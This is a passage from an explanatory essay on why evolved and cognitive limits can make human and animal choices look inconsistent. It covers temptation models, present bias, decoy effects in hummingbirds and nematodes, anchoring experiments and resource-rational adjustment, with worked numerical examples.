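Example 5 varies the quality of the information directly. Refusing succeeds one time in six, and accepting succeeds half the time on average. The agent knows nothing useful about the steak at hand, so it should always eat it, which takes a push of at least 1. Its signal about the hunt is sometimes exactly right and otherwise random. If the signal is right no more than two-thirds of the time, the agent should always hunt as well, and z can be zero. As the signal gets better, the best push towards the hunt falls to 5/6 when the signal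 is right 80% of the time and to 2/3 when it is always right. In that last case, z must be −1/3 or lower to keep the agent eating the steak at hand. Better information about hunting makes steak less attractive in general and increases the effect of having a steak present.

The pattern can fail. In Example 6, the agent's knowledge is worth more for the hunt than for the steak at hand, but only the hunt needs a correction. The hunt has the same probabilities and signals as the earlier example in which the agent was right about both acts on average but too keen on the option in close cases, so the agent again needs a slight discouragement, of about 0.06. The steak differs from the hunt only in that its probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2. When the agent is undecided, that probability averages 1/4, the same as for refusing, so the agent needs no correction.

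The sign of z can also change. If eating is slightly worse than refusing on average, a version of Example 4 gives z = +1/4, so the agent gets some pleasure from turning down a visible option. Samuelson and Swinkels still expect penalties to be more common. People probably know more about how to get things than about the effects of consuming them, and the things in front of us are usually there to be consumed. Evolution also shapes which things are salient, and feelings about an option are most useful where beliefs about it are least accurate. They suggest that sex is enjoyable because people are better at working out how to get it than what its benefits are. These guesses are plausible but rest mainly on introspection.

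### Snakes and mushrooms

Samuelson and Swinkels use similar reasoning to explain why many people fear snakes, even ones they know are harmless, while few fear mushrooms, though both can kill and both can be good to eat.

In one thought experiment, each visit to a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise nothing happens. Eating a poisonous mushroom is twice as deadly, killing 2 times in 1,000, but it makes survivors very ill, so they know to stop eating that kind. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no such warning. If they cross it every day for a year, they have about a 31% chance of dying.

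It is therefore useful to fear things that can kill us before we find out we were wrong about them, and the fear has to persist even when we believe we are safe, since that belief is the likely mistake. Samuelson and Swinkels invented the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They do not compare fears across many dangers, which would test the mechanism better than two familiar cases do.

### Present bias

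The more common explanation for giving in to the steak is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. The usual formula multiplies the value of everything later by a number β between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.7 and someone can have a pleasure worth 8 today or a benefit worth 10 tomorrow. Today the pleasure is worth more to them, 8 against 7. Yesterday, when both were in the future, the benefit would have been worth more, 7 against 5.6. *The Conceptual Foundations of Self-Control and its Link to Impulsivity and Attention* (Cobb-Clark, Silva-Goncalves and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that put β between 0.91 and 0.97 for money, and between 0.64 and 0.86 for other rewards.

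Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that present bias may have evolved to solve the same problem as choice-set dependence. The pleasure of eating comes immediately, while its effects on survival come later, so present bias gives people's beliefs about those effects less influence over what they eat. When people decide whether to hunt, almost everything comes later, including the meal, so the bias affects the pleasure and the survival effects equally and people's beliefs keep their full influence.

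In the steak example, an agent with β = 1/3 and no penalty for refusing would make all the same choices. Eating the steak at hand would be worth 0.125 plus a third of 0.6, or 0.325. Refusing would be worth 0.3 when the signal is 0.9, so the agent would eat, and 0.33 when the signal is 0.99, so it would refuse. It would also still turn down the hunt.

The explanations make different predictions about who has a reason to avoid temptation. A present-biased person has a reason to stay away from the steak if they expect to eat it, but is no worse off for having it there if they expect to refuse it. With choice-set dependence, a person has a reason to stay away in either case. Samuelson and Swinkels add that present bias cannot easily explain why dieters should not go shopping when hungry, because the food is for later in the week and today's hunger does not change when they will eat it.

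They also point out that if a person's wants depend on the choice set, ruling out an option helps only if doing so makes the option less salient. A present-biased person may want to rule it out even if it stays just as salient. In the Greek legend, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He may have been restraining a later self with different priorities, or knowing that he could not reach the Sirens may have made it less painful to stay away.

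### A theory of temptation

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) had already explained how an unchosen option can make someone worse off. Its example is a woman who wants a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. If she would rather go to a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish than to one that serves both, the hamburger tempts her. If she would also rather go to the restaurant that serves both than to one that serves only hamburgers, she expects to resist. Together, the two preferences show that she has self-control but finds it unpleasant to use.

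Gul and Pesendorfer's main assumption is that if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining the two ranks somewhere between them. Together with standard assumptions about consistent choice, this implies that the person values a menu A as

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

where both maxima are over the options x on the menu. Here u(x) is what an option is worth when there are no others, and v(x) is how tempting it is. Faced with the menu, the person picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks.

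The steak at hand fits this formula exactly. Let v be 1/4 for eating the steak and 0 for refusing it. When the signal for refusing is 0.99, u is 0.725 for eating and 0.99 for refusing. The agent compares 0.975 with 0.99, refuses, and ends up with 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74, as in the table. Gul and Pesendorfer take v as given, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels try to explain why a steak at hand has a v and a steak at the end of a hunt does not.

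The theories differ on whether an unchosen option can make someone better off. Gul and Pesendorfer assume it cannot, but in Samuelson and Swinkels's model it does whenever z is positive.

Gul and Pesendorfer also disagree with present-bias theories about the person's welfare. Present-bias theories usually treat the person as a series of selves who disagree, so taking away the hamburger helps the morning self at the expense of the lunchtime self. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, her preferences do not change between morning and lunch, and taking away the hamburger simply makes her better off.

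### Do people pay to avoid temptations they would resist?

It is hard to observe people making a choice they would rather not have. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, created this situation in a laboratory at New York University. Each of 120 participants wrote down an incredible or strange thing that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter looked at it in front of everyone and acted surprised. The participants then had to spend up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, they had to type the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer. Anyone who read the story gave up the payment for one of the five answers.

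Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and the freedom to decide during the task. Half the time, Toussaert ignored the ranking and let participants decide during the task. Otherwise, the higher they had ranked an arrangement, the more likely they were to get it.

The most common ranking put no access first, the freedom to decide second and certain access last. The agent facing the steak ranks its options this way when it expects to resist. 43 people (35.8%) gave this ranking, compared with the 7.7% that random answers would produce. Toussaert also reclassified people by whether they would give up money or do extra minutes of work to get one arrangement instead of the next. On that basis, 25 of the 43 still had this ranking, as did three people who had originally tied no access with the freedom to decide, making 28 in total (23.3%).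 Only three people ranked no access first and tied the other two, as simple present bias implies for people who expect to give in.

All but one of the 43 predicted that someone with their ranking would not read the story. Of the 27 who ended up free to decide, one read it, compared with 15 of the 60 other participants who had that freedom. People who think they might occasionally give in could produce the same ranking, but they should pay more to remove the story when they think giving in is more likely. Toussaert found no sign of this. Instead, those who were interested in the story offered more to remove it (20 cents) than those who were not (7 cents). With only 43 people, these comparisons are rough.

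Toussaert's result is good evidence against simple present bias in this setting, but it does not require a utility that depends on unchosen options. Among participants without access to the story, 52% got all five answers right, compared with 32% of those who were free to read it. The gap was similar but only marginally significant after Toussaert accounted for participants' rankings. Those without access also gave about 0.4 more correct answers on average, which was worth 80 cents. The 43 offered an average of 14 cents to remove the choice, and someone who cared only about money could have paid that to avoid being distracted.

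Cobb-Clark and colleagues ran a similar test with 443 Australian adults over four weekly sessions. Participants watched slightly blurred numbers for pay and could take breaks to watch funny videos, which lowered their expected earnings. Two hundred preferred a limit of one break to deciding as they went, and were willing to do extra work to get it. Of these, 138 expected to take no more than their ideal number of breaks even if they were free to decide, but 67 of the 138 took more. Toussaert's participants predicted their own behaviour much better, perhaps because they were predicting less than two hours ahead. So some people who would work to avoid a temptation they expect to resist would have given in to it.

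Cobb-Clark and colleagues also measured present bias. They asked participants to divide extra work between two dates, first a week in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. Present-biased people should move work away from the earlier date once it comes. The amount of work participants moved had almost no correlation (about −0.04) with whether they wanted the limit on breaks. Present bias and the wish to avoid temptation seem largely separate, though a weak measure of either would also produce a low correlation.

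Experiments with food are closer to the steak example. Raio and Glimcher (2021), in *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, gave 32 hungry dieters $10 each and asked what they would pay to replace a tempting food with a less tempting one for half an hour. They offered $1.57 on average, and 22% later ate the tempting food. Another 34 dieters, who would lose a $15 bonus if they ate it, offered $2.85 on average, and nobody who faced the food ate it. Paying to remove a food that one then resists is consistent with a cost of self-control. But in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, a penalty for eating makes no difference to someone who was certain to resist anyway. The higher offers must therefore have come from people who would otherwise have given in, or who feared that they might, so the offers probably reflect both a wish to avoid the effort of resisting and a wish to avoid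 giving in.

How hard it is to resist may also change over time. Houser, Schunk and colleagues (2018), in *Temptation and commitment in the laboratory*, found that most people who gave in or paid to remove a tempting option did so at the first opportunity. Some waited, which would make sense if self-control gets harder with use. Raio and Glimcher found no average rise in their dieters' offers over half an hour of exposure.

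The evolutionary part of Samuelson and Swinkels's theory implies that visible options should be hardest to refuse where our ancestors' beliefs about them were least reliable. None of these experiments tests this, because the experimenters did not compare temptations that differ in that reliability. They also did not separate an option's availability from its salience. For instance, when Toussaert's participants lost access to the story, they also lost the box for entering its access code.

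Some of the demand for restrictions may be confusion. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts committing them to go to the gym. Many accepted and exercised more, but their decisions partly reflected mistaken beliefs and random error in judging what the contracts were worth. In *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, Suchy and Toussaert (2024) planned to check for such errors by asking people about the same restaurant meals twice, using three methods. Random error alone is unlikely to explain why 43 of 120 people in the story experiment chose the same one of 13 possible rankings. But 18 of those 43 would not pay even a cent, or work an extra minute, to have no access to the story rather than be free to decide.

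## What other evolved limits make choices look inconsistent?

Samuelson and Swinkels attribute odd preferences to how poorly people interpret evidence. Other economists and biologists start from different limits: feelings can't register every difference, food available today may be gone tomorrow, and natural selection may have to compensate for a distortion it can't remove. Some of these limits cause real mistakes, while others produce choices that only look like mistakes because an observer has left something out.

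### Feelings that adjust to what is on offer

Pleasure depends on physical processes in the brain, so it has a maximum and a minimum, and people can't tell apart two pleasures that are nearly equal. Robson compares this with measuring an unknown voltage. The voltmeter is only useful when set to roughly the right range, because the needle doesn't move if the range is too high and jumps to the top if it is too low.

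In Robson's simplest case, an animal compares two options but can feel only whether each is above or below some threshold. If both are on the same side, it picks at random. Robson proves that the animal makes the fewest errors when the threshold is at the median of the options it meets.

Suppose the options are trees, and in a poor season they are equally likely to have any number of fruit from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 50, the animal picks the worse tree 25% of the time. In a good season, the trees have between 40 and 140 fruit. If the threshold stays at 50, nearly every tree feels good and the error rate rises to 41%. Moving the threshold to 90 brings it back to 25%. Adding thresholds also reduces errors. Robson and Robalino show that with nine of them, spaced so that a tenth of the options fall in each interval, the error rate is 5%.

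The adjustment changes which differences the animal responds to. In the poor season it always prefers a tree with 60 fruit to one with 45, but it chooses at random between 80 and 95. In the good season it is the other way round. More fruit is better for the animal in both seasons, but an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would take consistent choices as a sign of a large difference in value, and would conclude that the animal's values had changed.

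Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, apply the same reasoning to happiness. Their agent can only feel happiness between 0 and 1, and can't rank two actions whose expected happiness is too close. Suppose the best way of gathering food brings in 10 units on average, the next best brings in 9, and luck gives each a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no food to 1 at 20 units, the two methods would differ in expected happiness by only 0.05. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 units, they would differ by about 0.2, which is easier to notice. Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is always best under their assumptions. As the agent gets better at noticing differences, the best place for the jump approaches the amount it can expect from its best action.

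That amount changes, so the jump has to move. If good and bad conditions tend to persist, last year's harvest is a good guide to this year's, and people should be happy when they beat it. If neighbours share the same weather, their harvest helps to separate effort from luck. One of Rayo and Becker's examples combines the two, setting the reference point at a person's own last harvest plus the change in the neighbours' average. Someone who got 10 last year, while the neighbours' average rose from 12 to 15, needs 13 this year to be happy. If they get 10 again and the neighbours' average stays at 15, they need only 10 the year after. The model therefore predicts that a neighbour's new wealth hurts more than wealth the neighbour has always had.

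Experiments suggest that animals do judge rewards by comparison. Robson cites a 1949 experiment in which rats switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than rats that had received the large reward all along. He also cites recordings from monkeys in which many neurons responded to the better of two rewards, whatever the rewards were. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that limited precision is the reason for the comparison.

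The theory also implies that precision should be greatest where it is most useful. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, finds that utility should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes greatly reduce fitness. People may therefore be poor at comparing kinds of options their ancestors rarely faced, even when the stakes are high.

### Wanting to move to California

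If people knew that success would raise their reference point, they would have less reason to pursue it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that natural selection might therefore have kept people from anticipating the change. They distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which is the satisfaction that follows it.

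The agent makes two choices, such as whether to move to California and then how much time to spend surfing. The first choice affects what is best later, so the agent has to consider the total result of both when making it. But once the outcome of the first choice is known, the agent's feelings are more useful if they respond to what is still undecided.

Suppose that the best first choice brings 10 units of fitness on average and the best second choice brings 5. When making the first choice, the agent expects to be happy with any total above 15. If the first choice then brings 14, the standard rises to 14 + 5 = 19. A second choice that brings 4 makes the total 18, which feels like a failure even though the agent had expected to be happy with it. If the first choice instead brings 6, the standard falls to 6 + 5 = 11. A second choice that brings 7 then makes the total 13, which feels like a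 success even though the agent had expected it to feel like a failure. On average, both good and bad outcomes feel less extreme than the agent expected.

Robson and Samuelson suggest that this explains a 1998 finding by Schkade and Kahneman. Students in Michigan and Los Angeles reported similar satisfaction with life, but the Michigan students predicted that people in Los Angeles would be more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that someone who moved for the weather might be making a mistake. Robson and Robalino reply that the move need not be a mistake, because decision utility leads to the best decision about moving and experienced utility leads to the best decisions after the move.

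"Best" here means best for fitness, so the reply doesn't show that the move would be good for the person. The survey is also weak evidence for the model. The students were predicting other people's satisfaction and may have thought too much about the weather because the question was about California.

### When circular choices are the best ones

Choices can also look inconsistent because of what the chooser expects to happen next. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the work, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result depends on the assumptions that the options available now are a guide to those available soon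 and that some options take longer to handle than others.

In a simplified example, an animal has two hours left before dark. A large nut gives 10 units of energy but takes both hours to open. Figs give 7 units in one hour, after which other animals will have eaten the rest. Leaves give 6 units an hour and will still be there later.

| Foods available | Best plan | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
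| Nut and figs | Nut (10) | Figs, then nothing (7) |
| Figs and leaves | Figs, then leaves (13) | Leaves for both hours (12) |
| Nut and leaves | Leaves for both hours (12) | Nut (10) |
| All three | Figs, then leaves (13) | Leaves for both hours (12) |

The animal picks the nut over the figs, the figs over the leaves, and the leaves over the nut. Adding leaves to the nut and figs also makes the animal switch from the nut to the figs, as a decoy would. The leaves make the figs a better choice by giving the animal something to eat afterwards, but an observer might think they are irrelevant because they take as long to eat as figs and give less energy.

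The animal always chooses the plan with the most total energy, but an observer who recorded only the first food it ate would find no consistent ranking of foods. If the figs were going to last, the animal would eat them for both hours whenever they were available, and the cycle would disappear.

An animal's energy reserves can also make its choices look inconsistent. Houston, McNamara and Steer (*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, 2007) show that an option can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck even if the animal doesn't choose it now. For instance, the availability of a food source that could save the animal from starving might change how much energy the animal needs to keep in reserve, and so which of two other sources it should use now.

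### Two distortions that partly cancel

Removing one error doesn't always improve a decision if another remains. Herold and Netzer (2023) use this idea in *Second-best probability weighting* to explain why people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. They argue that this weighting can make up for distortions in how people value the outcomes.

For example, suppose a forager can have 10 fruit for certain or a 15% chance of 100. The gamble yields 15 fruit on average, so it is the better choice. But suppose 100 fruit feel only five times as good as 10. If the certain 10 fruit have a value of 1, the gamble has a value of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and the forager turns it down. If the forager treats 15% as though it were 25%, the gamble's value rises to 1.25 and the forager takes it. Teaching this forager to judge probabilities accurately, without changing how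 the fruit feel, would make the forager get less food on average.

The correction doesn't always work. Suppose a forager can have 2 fruit for certain or a 15% chance of 10, and 2 fruit feel a fifth as good as 10. The gamble averages only 1.5 fruit, but if the 15% chance is treated as 25%, the gamble feels a quarter as good as 10 fruit, so the forager takes it. Whether the two distortions help overall depends on how often each kind of gamble comes up. To show that probability weighting evolved for this reason, researchers would need to know something about the gambles our ancestors faced.

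### Experiments with animals

If evolved limits cause inconsistent choices, other species should make them too. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, tested 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Canada with a plate of 18 small wells that served as artificial flowers. Target flowers held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution, and Competitor flowers held 45 microlitres of 30% solution. In one treatment the researchers added Decoy flowers with 10 microlitres of 35% solution, which was less in volume and concentration than the Target but more concentrated than the Competitor. They marked each type with coloured rings and counted each bird's last 100 choices in each treatment, when it had had time to learn the colours.

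They predicted that the decoy would make the Target more popular, as it does with people. Instead, preference shifted overall towards the Competitor. Seven birds chose one of the original flowers more often when the decoy was present, which should not happen if each flower has a fixed value. For six of them, that flower was the Competitor. The order of preference stayed the same in both treatments, with the Competitor first.

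The decoy seems to have affected the birds, but the experiment did not reproduce the human effect. Hunger might explain the shift, because birds in the decoy treatment spent some visits on flowers with little sugar, and the Competitor had more than twice as much sugar per flower as the Target.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* tested this kind of explanation with starlings. Researchers can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by eating, so animals trained with a poor third option, or decoy, may be hungrier than those trained without it. The decoy affected the starlings' choices only when the birds' energy state differed between treatments. This casts doubt on earlier animal experiments that did not control for hunger. Bateson and colleagues cite two such lines of work, in which grey jays and honeybees made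 intransitive choices between foods that differed in two respects.

Slime moulds are harder to explain this way because they don't need training. Latty and Beekman (2011) offered these single-celled organisms foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. The slime moulds' choices were transitive, but their preference for one food rose when the researchers added a worse one.

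*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a larger effect in nematode worms. When the worms could choose between two odours and a neutral liquid, about twice as many went to the first odour as to the second. When a third odour replaced the neutral liquid, about twice as many went to the second as to the first, although only about 10% went to the third.

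Results from monkeys are mixed. Cohen and Santos (2017) found no decoy effect in capuchins. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys sometimes chose foods in a cycle when they were full, and chose more consistently when hungry. In its example, a monkey chose only twice between each pair of foods, so a few careless choices could have produced a cycle, and a full monkey has little reason to be careful.

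The experiments show that context affects choices in very different species, including one with no brain. The effect differed between species, and the hummingbirds' choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

### Biased beliefs, or only biased acts?

Some errors do more harm than others. Someone who jumps away from a stick loses a moment, but someone who steps on a snake may die. In 2000 Martie Haselton and David Buss based error management theory on this asymmetry. The theory holds that selection favours biases that make the more harmful error rarer.

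If a needless jump does 1 unit of harm and failing to jump away from a snake does 100, jumping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above about 1%. A person who correctly thinks the chance is 2% should jump, and will nearly always be jumping away from a stick. Their behaviour is biased towards jumping even though their belief is accurate. Another person might jump only when they think a snake is more likely than not, but overestimate the chance so much that they jump in the same situations.

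*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) argues that many evolutionary accounts of overconfidence and optimism don't explain why selection would favour the biased belief. Selection acts on what animals do, and an animal with accurate beliefs that takes consequences into account can do just as well as a biased one. It may do better, since one belief often guides several decisions. Someone who overestimates the number of snakes will jump at the right times but may also abandon a good campsite.

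In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues defend the theory by arguing that biased beliefs may be the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints. McKay and Efferson had already argued in 2010 that the theory needs such a constraint, because without one it is just ordinary decision-making in which some errors are worse than others. One such constraint may be that people can't adjust their caution separately for each danger, though they can come to overestimate particular dangers.

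Marshall and colleagues seem to be right that a biased act is not evidence of a biased belief, and the defenders are right that a constraint could favour a biased belief. But Samuelson and Swinkels's model shows that even a constraint on beliefs doesn't determine whether selection favours biased ones, since selection can correct for bad beliefs by changing wants instead.

Changing the consequences of a mistake would help tell these explanations apart. In boots that no snake can bite through, a person with accurate beliefs and a reasonable fear of bites should stop jumping. A person who overestimates the number of snakes should also stop, but would still lose money betting that the next stick was a snake. A person with a built-in dislike of snakes might bet sensibly but keep jumping.

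### Adaptation, by-product or mismatch?

It is easy to invent an evolutionary benefit for almost any odd choice, but an adaptation should have spread because of its benefit, not as a by-product of something else that was useful. An adaptation to one environment can also do harm in another. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that a laboratory is a new environment for most animals, so a rule that works well in the wild may do badly there. They add that the researcher may be wrong about what the animal is trying to maximise.

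Mismatch is more convincing when it predicts when a mistake should occur. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave starlings a choice between options with different probabilities of food. The starlings strongly preferred the option with the lower probability if they learned straight after choosing it whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use the information and got less food as a result. In the wild, early information is useful because a predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase. When the researchers delayed the information until just before the outcome, when it would save hardly any time, the preference for the worse option disappeared.

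The nematodes' reversal looks more like a by-product. The researchers traced it to the way one odour changes the response to another within single sensory neurons. Finding this mechanism doesn't rule out adaptation, since adaptations have mechanisms too. The by-product explanation would be stronger if the reversal persisted where it left the worms with less food, and if changing the neurons to remove it also made the worms worse at something useful, such as detecting faint smells.

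To show that a behaviour is adaptive, researchers also have to compare it with simpler alternatives. Some animals value a food more if they usually found it when they were hungry, and biologists had argued that this could be adaptive. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) tested the claim in a simulated environment that switched between good and scarce periods, where agents died if they ran out of energy. Simple rules suited to an agent with little computing power did better than valuing food in this way.

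A rule that beats its rivals in a simulation may not have evolved for that reason, because the researcher chooses the simulated environment. Measuring how choices affect survival and reproduction in the wild would provide better evidence. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* calls for this kind of work on biases in food choice, after finding large differences between individual monkeys. If those differences are stable, researchers could check whether the monkeys with the strongest bias find less food or leave fewer offspring.

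## Are anchoring and other mental shortcuts a sensible use of limited thought?

Explanations based on the limits of thought in the moment are easier to test than evolutionary ones, because an experimenter can change how long people have to think or the penalty for a mistake, but cannot rerun human evolution. According to these explanations, a person who takes a mental shortcut accepts some error in return for less effort. Anchoring is a good test case because researchers have modelled it in detail. It can also change the price people put on things, which an observer might take as a measure of how much they value them.

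### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MIT business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. A random device chose which answers could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

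| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so each group's average is rough. But the digits and the prices had a statistically significant correlation for all six products, ranging from 0.32 to 0.52. The digits are random, so students with high and low numbers should have had similar tastes. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that the same person could value an item at $10 or $30 depending on this kind of accident.

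The prices were still orderly relative to each other. At least 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

They explain it with a student whose number ends in 25. She has no exact price in mind for either wine, only a range of $5 to $30 for the average one and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Since $25 falls within both ranges, her tastes do not determine whether she should buy either one at that price. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, she will then price it at $25 or more, and the rare wine higher still. With a different number, she might have given much lower prices that were just as consistent.

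This is awkward for the revealed-preference method, which tests for inconsistent choices. Someone who remembers her earlier choices and sticks to them can satisfy transitivity, and so pass the test, even if chance set the overall level of the prices she puts on things.

Ariely and colleagues also used an experience people could sample first, to rule out the possibility that the students simply did not know how much they would enjoy the products. They played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people and asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again for 10 cents. They asked others about 50 cents, and gave a third group no number. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths, over nine rounds. On average, the 50-cent group wanted 59.6 cents, the 10-cent group 39.8 cents, and the group without a number 43.9 cents. The gap did not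 shrink with experience. Within each group, people consistently asked for more money for longer tones.

An auction did not remove the effect either. Groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid for listening to tones, after considering either 10 cents or $1. Bids moved closer together within each group, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not converge. For a 60-second tone, the 10-cent groups bid 67 cents on average and the $1 groups bid $2.11.

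Another experiment used longer tones and the first three digits of the students' social security numbers. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. Afterwards, the students ranked the tone among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. An observer who relied on the prices would conclude that students with high numbers disliked the tone more, but they did not rank it as any more annoying than the other students did.

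### Does the effect replicate?

Later experiments on prices have often found weaker anchoring effects. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant tone and found a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect. In another experiment, a large sample of participants saw a price they could tell was random, and it made no difference to how much they would accept for a bottle of wine. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), Yoon, Fong and Dimoka describe results as inconsistent for preferences but robust for classic anchoring tasks. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled experiments on buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies.

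The most recent overall estimate comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds. On average, people who considered a high number gave answers 0.825 standard deviations higher than people who considered a low one (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the high group gives a higher answer than about 80% of the low group. The effect remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

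However, the results vary far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when it measured something other than what people were judging, or when people saw it without comparing anything to it. A social security number is random, so the keyboard prices probably overstate how much an arbitrary number usually changes a price. There is good evidence that anchoring exists, but much less evidence that a random number can routinely triple what someone will pay.

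### The cost of thinking

Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people use the mental strategies with the best balance of accuracy and cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express this as a formula. Among the strategies that a person's brain can carry out, the best one has the highest value of

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

where E means the expected value, u(result) is the utility of the judgement or act that the strategy leads to, and the cost covers the time and mental resources it uses up.

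In a simple example from Savage, a person bets on a remote digit of π. A guess is right one time in ten, so if the prize is £10, guessing is worth £1. Working out the digit is worth £10 minus the cost of the work. If the work costs more than £9, the person should guess.

Applying the formula before each decision would itself take thought, but people do not have to do this. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and development have already given people good strategies for most situations. They expect these strategies to be imperfect, because evolution and learning have limits too.

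The formula differs from the standard economic one only in the cost term, but this changes what counts as a mistake. The best available strategy can still produce answers that are wrong in a predictable direction.

### Adjusting from an anchor

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on. People's estimates of the percentage were then too close to that number. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number, called the anchor, and adjust, but stop too soon. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder (2017) and three colleagues ask whether it could be best to stop early.

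In one model of anchoring, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to the current estimate. They always adopt a new value that seems more plausible, and sometimes adopt one that seems less plausible, though less often the worse it seems. After enough steps, the estimate reflects what the person believes and no longer depends on the anchor. But every step takes time, so the best number of steps minimises the expected loss from error plus the loss from time spent.

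The average estimate after t steps is roughly

rᵗ × a + (1 − rᵗ) × x

where a is the anchor, x is the correct value, and r is the fraction of the gap that remains after each step. Suppose r is 1/2, the correct value is 50, and the anchor is 90. The first step closes 20 of the 40 units between them, the second closes 10, the third 5, and the fourth 2.5. If each unit of error costs 1 and each step costs 4, the third step is worth taking and the fourth is not. The person stops at 55.

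The table gives the results for this anchor and for one of 10. It leaves out the randomness in the full model.

| Cost of a step | Cost of a unit of error | Best number of steps | Estimate from 10 | Estimate from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 45 | 55 |
| 8 (time pressure) | 1 | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 (incentive for accuracy) | 4 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Some bias remains in every row because each step gains half as much as the one before but costs the same. Bringing the gap below 0.1 would take nine steps. At the first row's costs, the last six steps would cost 24 in total and remove an error worth less than 5.

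The model therefore predicts more bias when time is more valuable and less bias when errors have worse consequences. It can also explain why people anchor on numbers they come up with themselves. For example, many people asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest start from 100°C and adjust downwards.

It is less clear how the model applies to the price of a keyboard. When people estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, there is a correct answer that they can approach in steps. But if Ariely and colleagues are right that people have only a range of acceptable prices, there may be no exact price for them to find by thinking longer.

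### Predicting when the bus will leave

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested the model by varying the penalties for error and for time. Participants saw when a traveller had reached a bus stop and used the timetable and examples of earlier delays to predict when the traveller would get on a bus. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 10 points for each unit of error, 30 points for each second they took, both, or neither.

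Participants in the first experiment received no number, so they had to use their own starting points. In the second, they first said whether the traveller would leave before or after a particular time. The researchers estimated how far people moved from their starting point towards the correct answer.

| Costs | Adjustment from own starting point | Adjustment when given a number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
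| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

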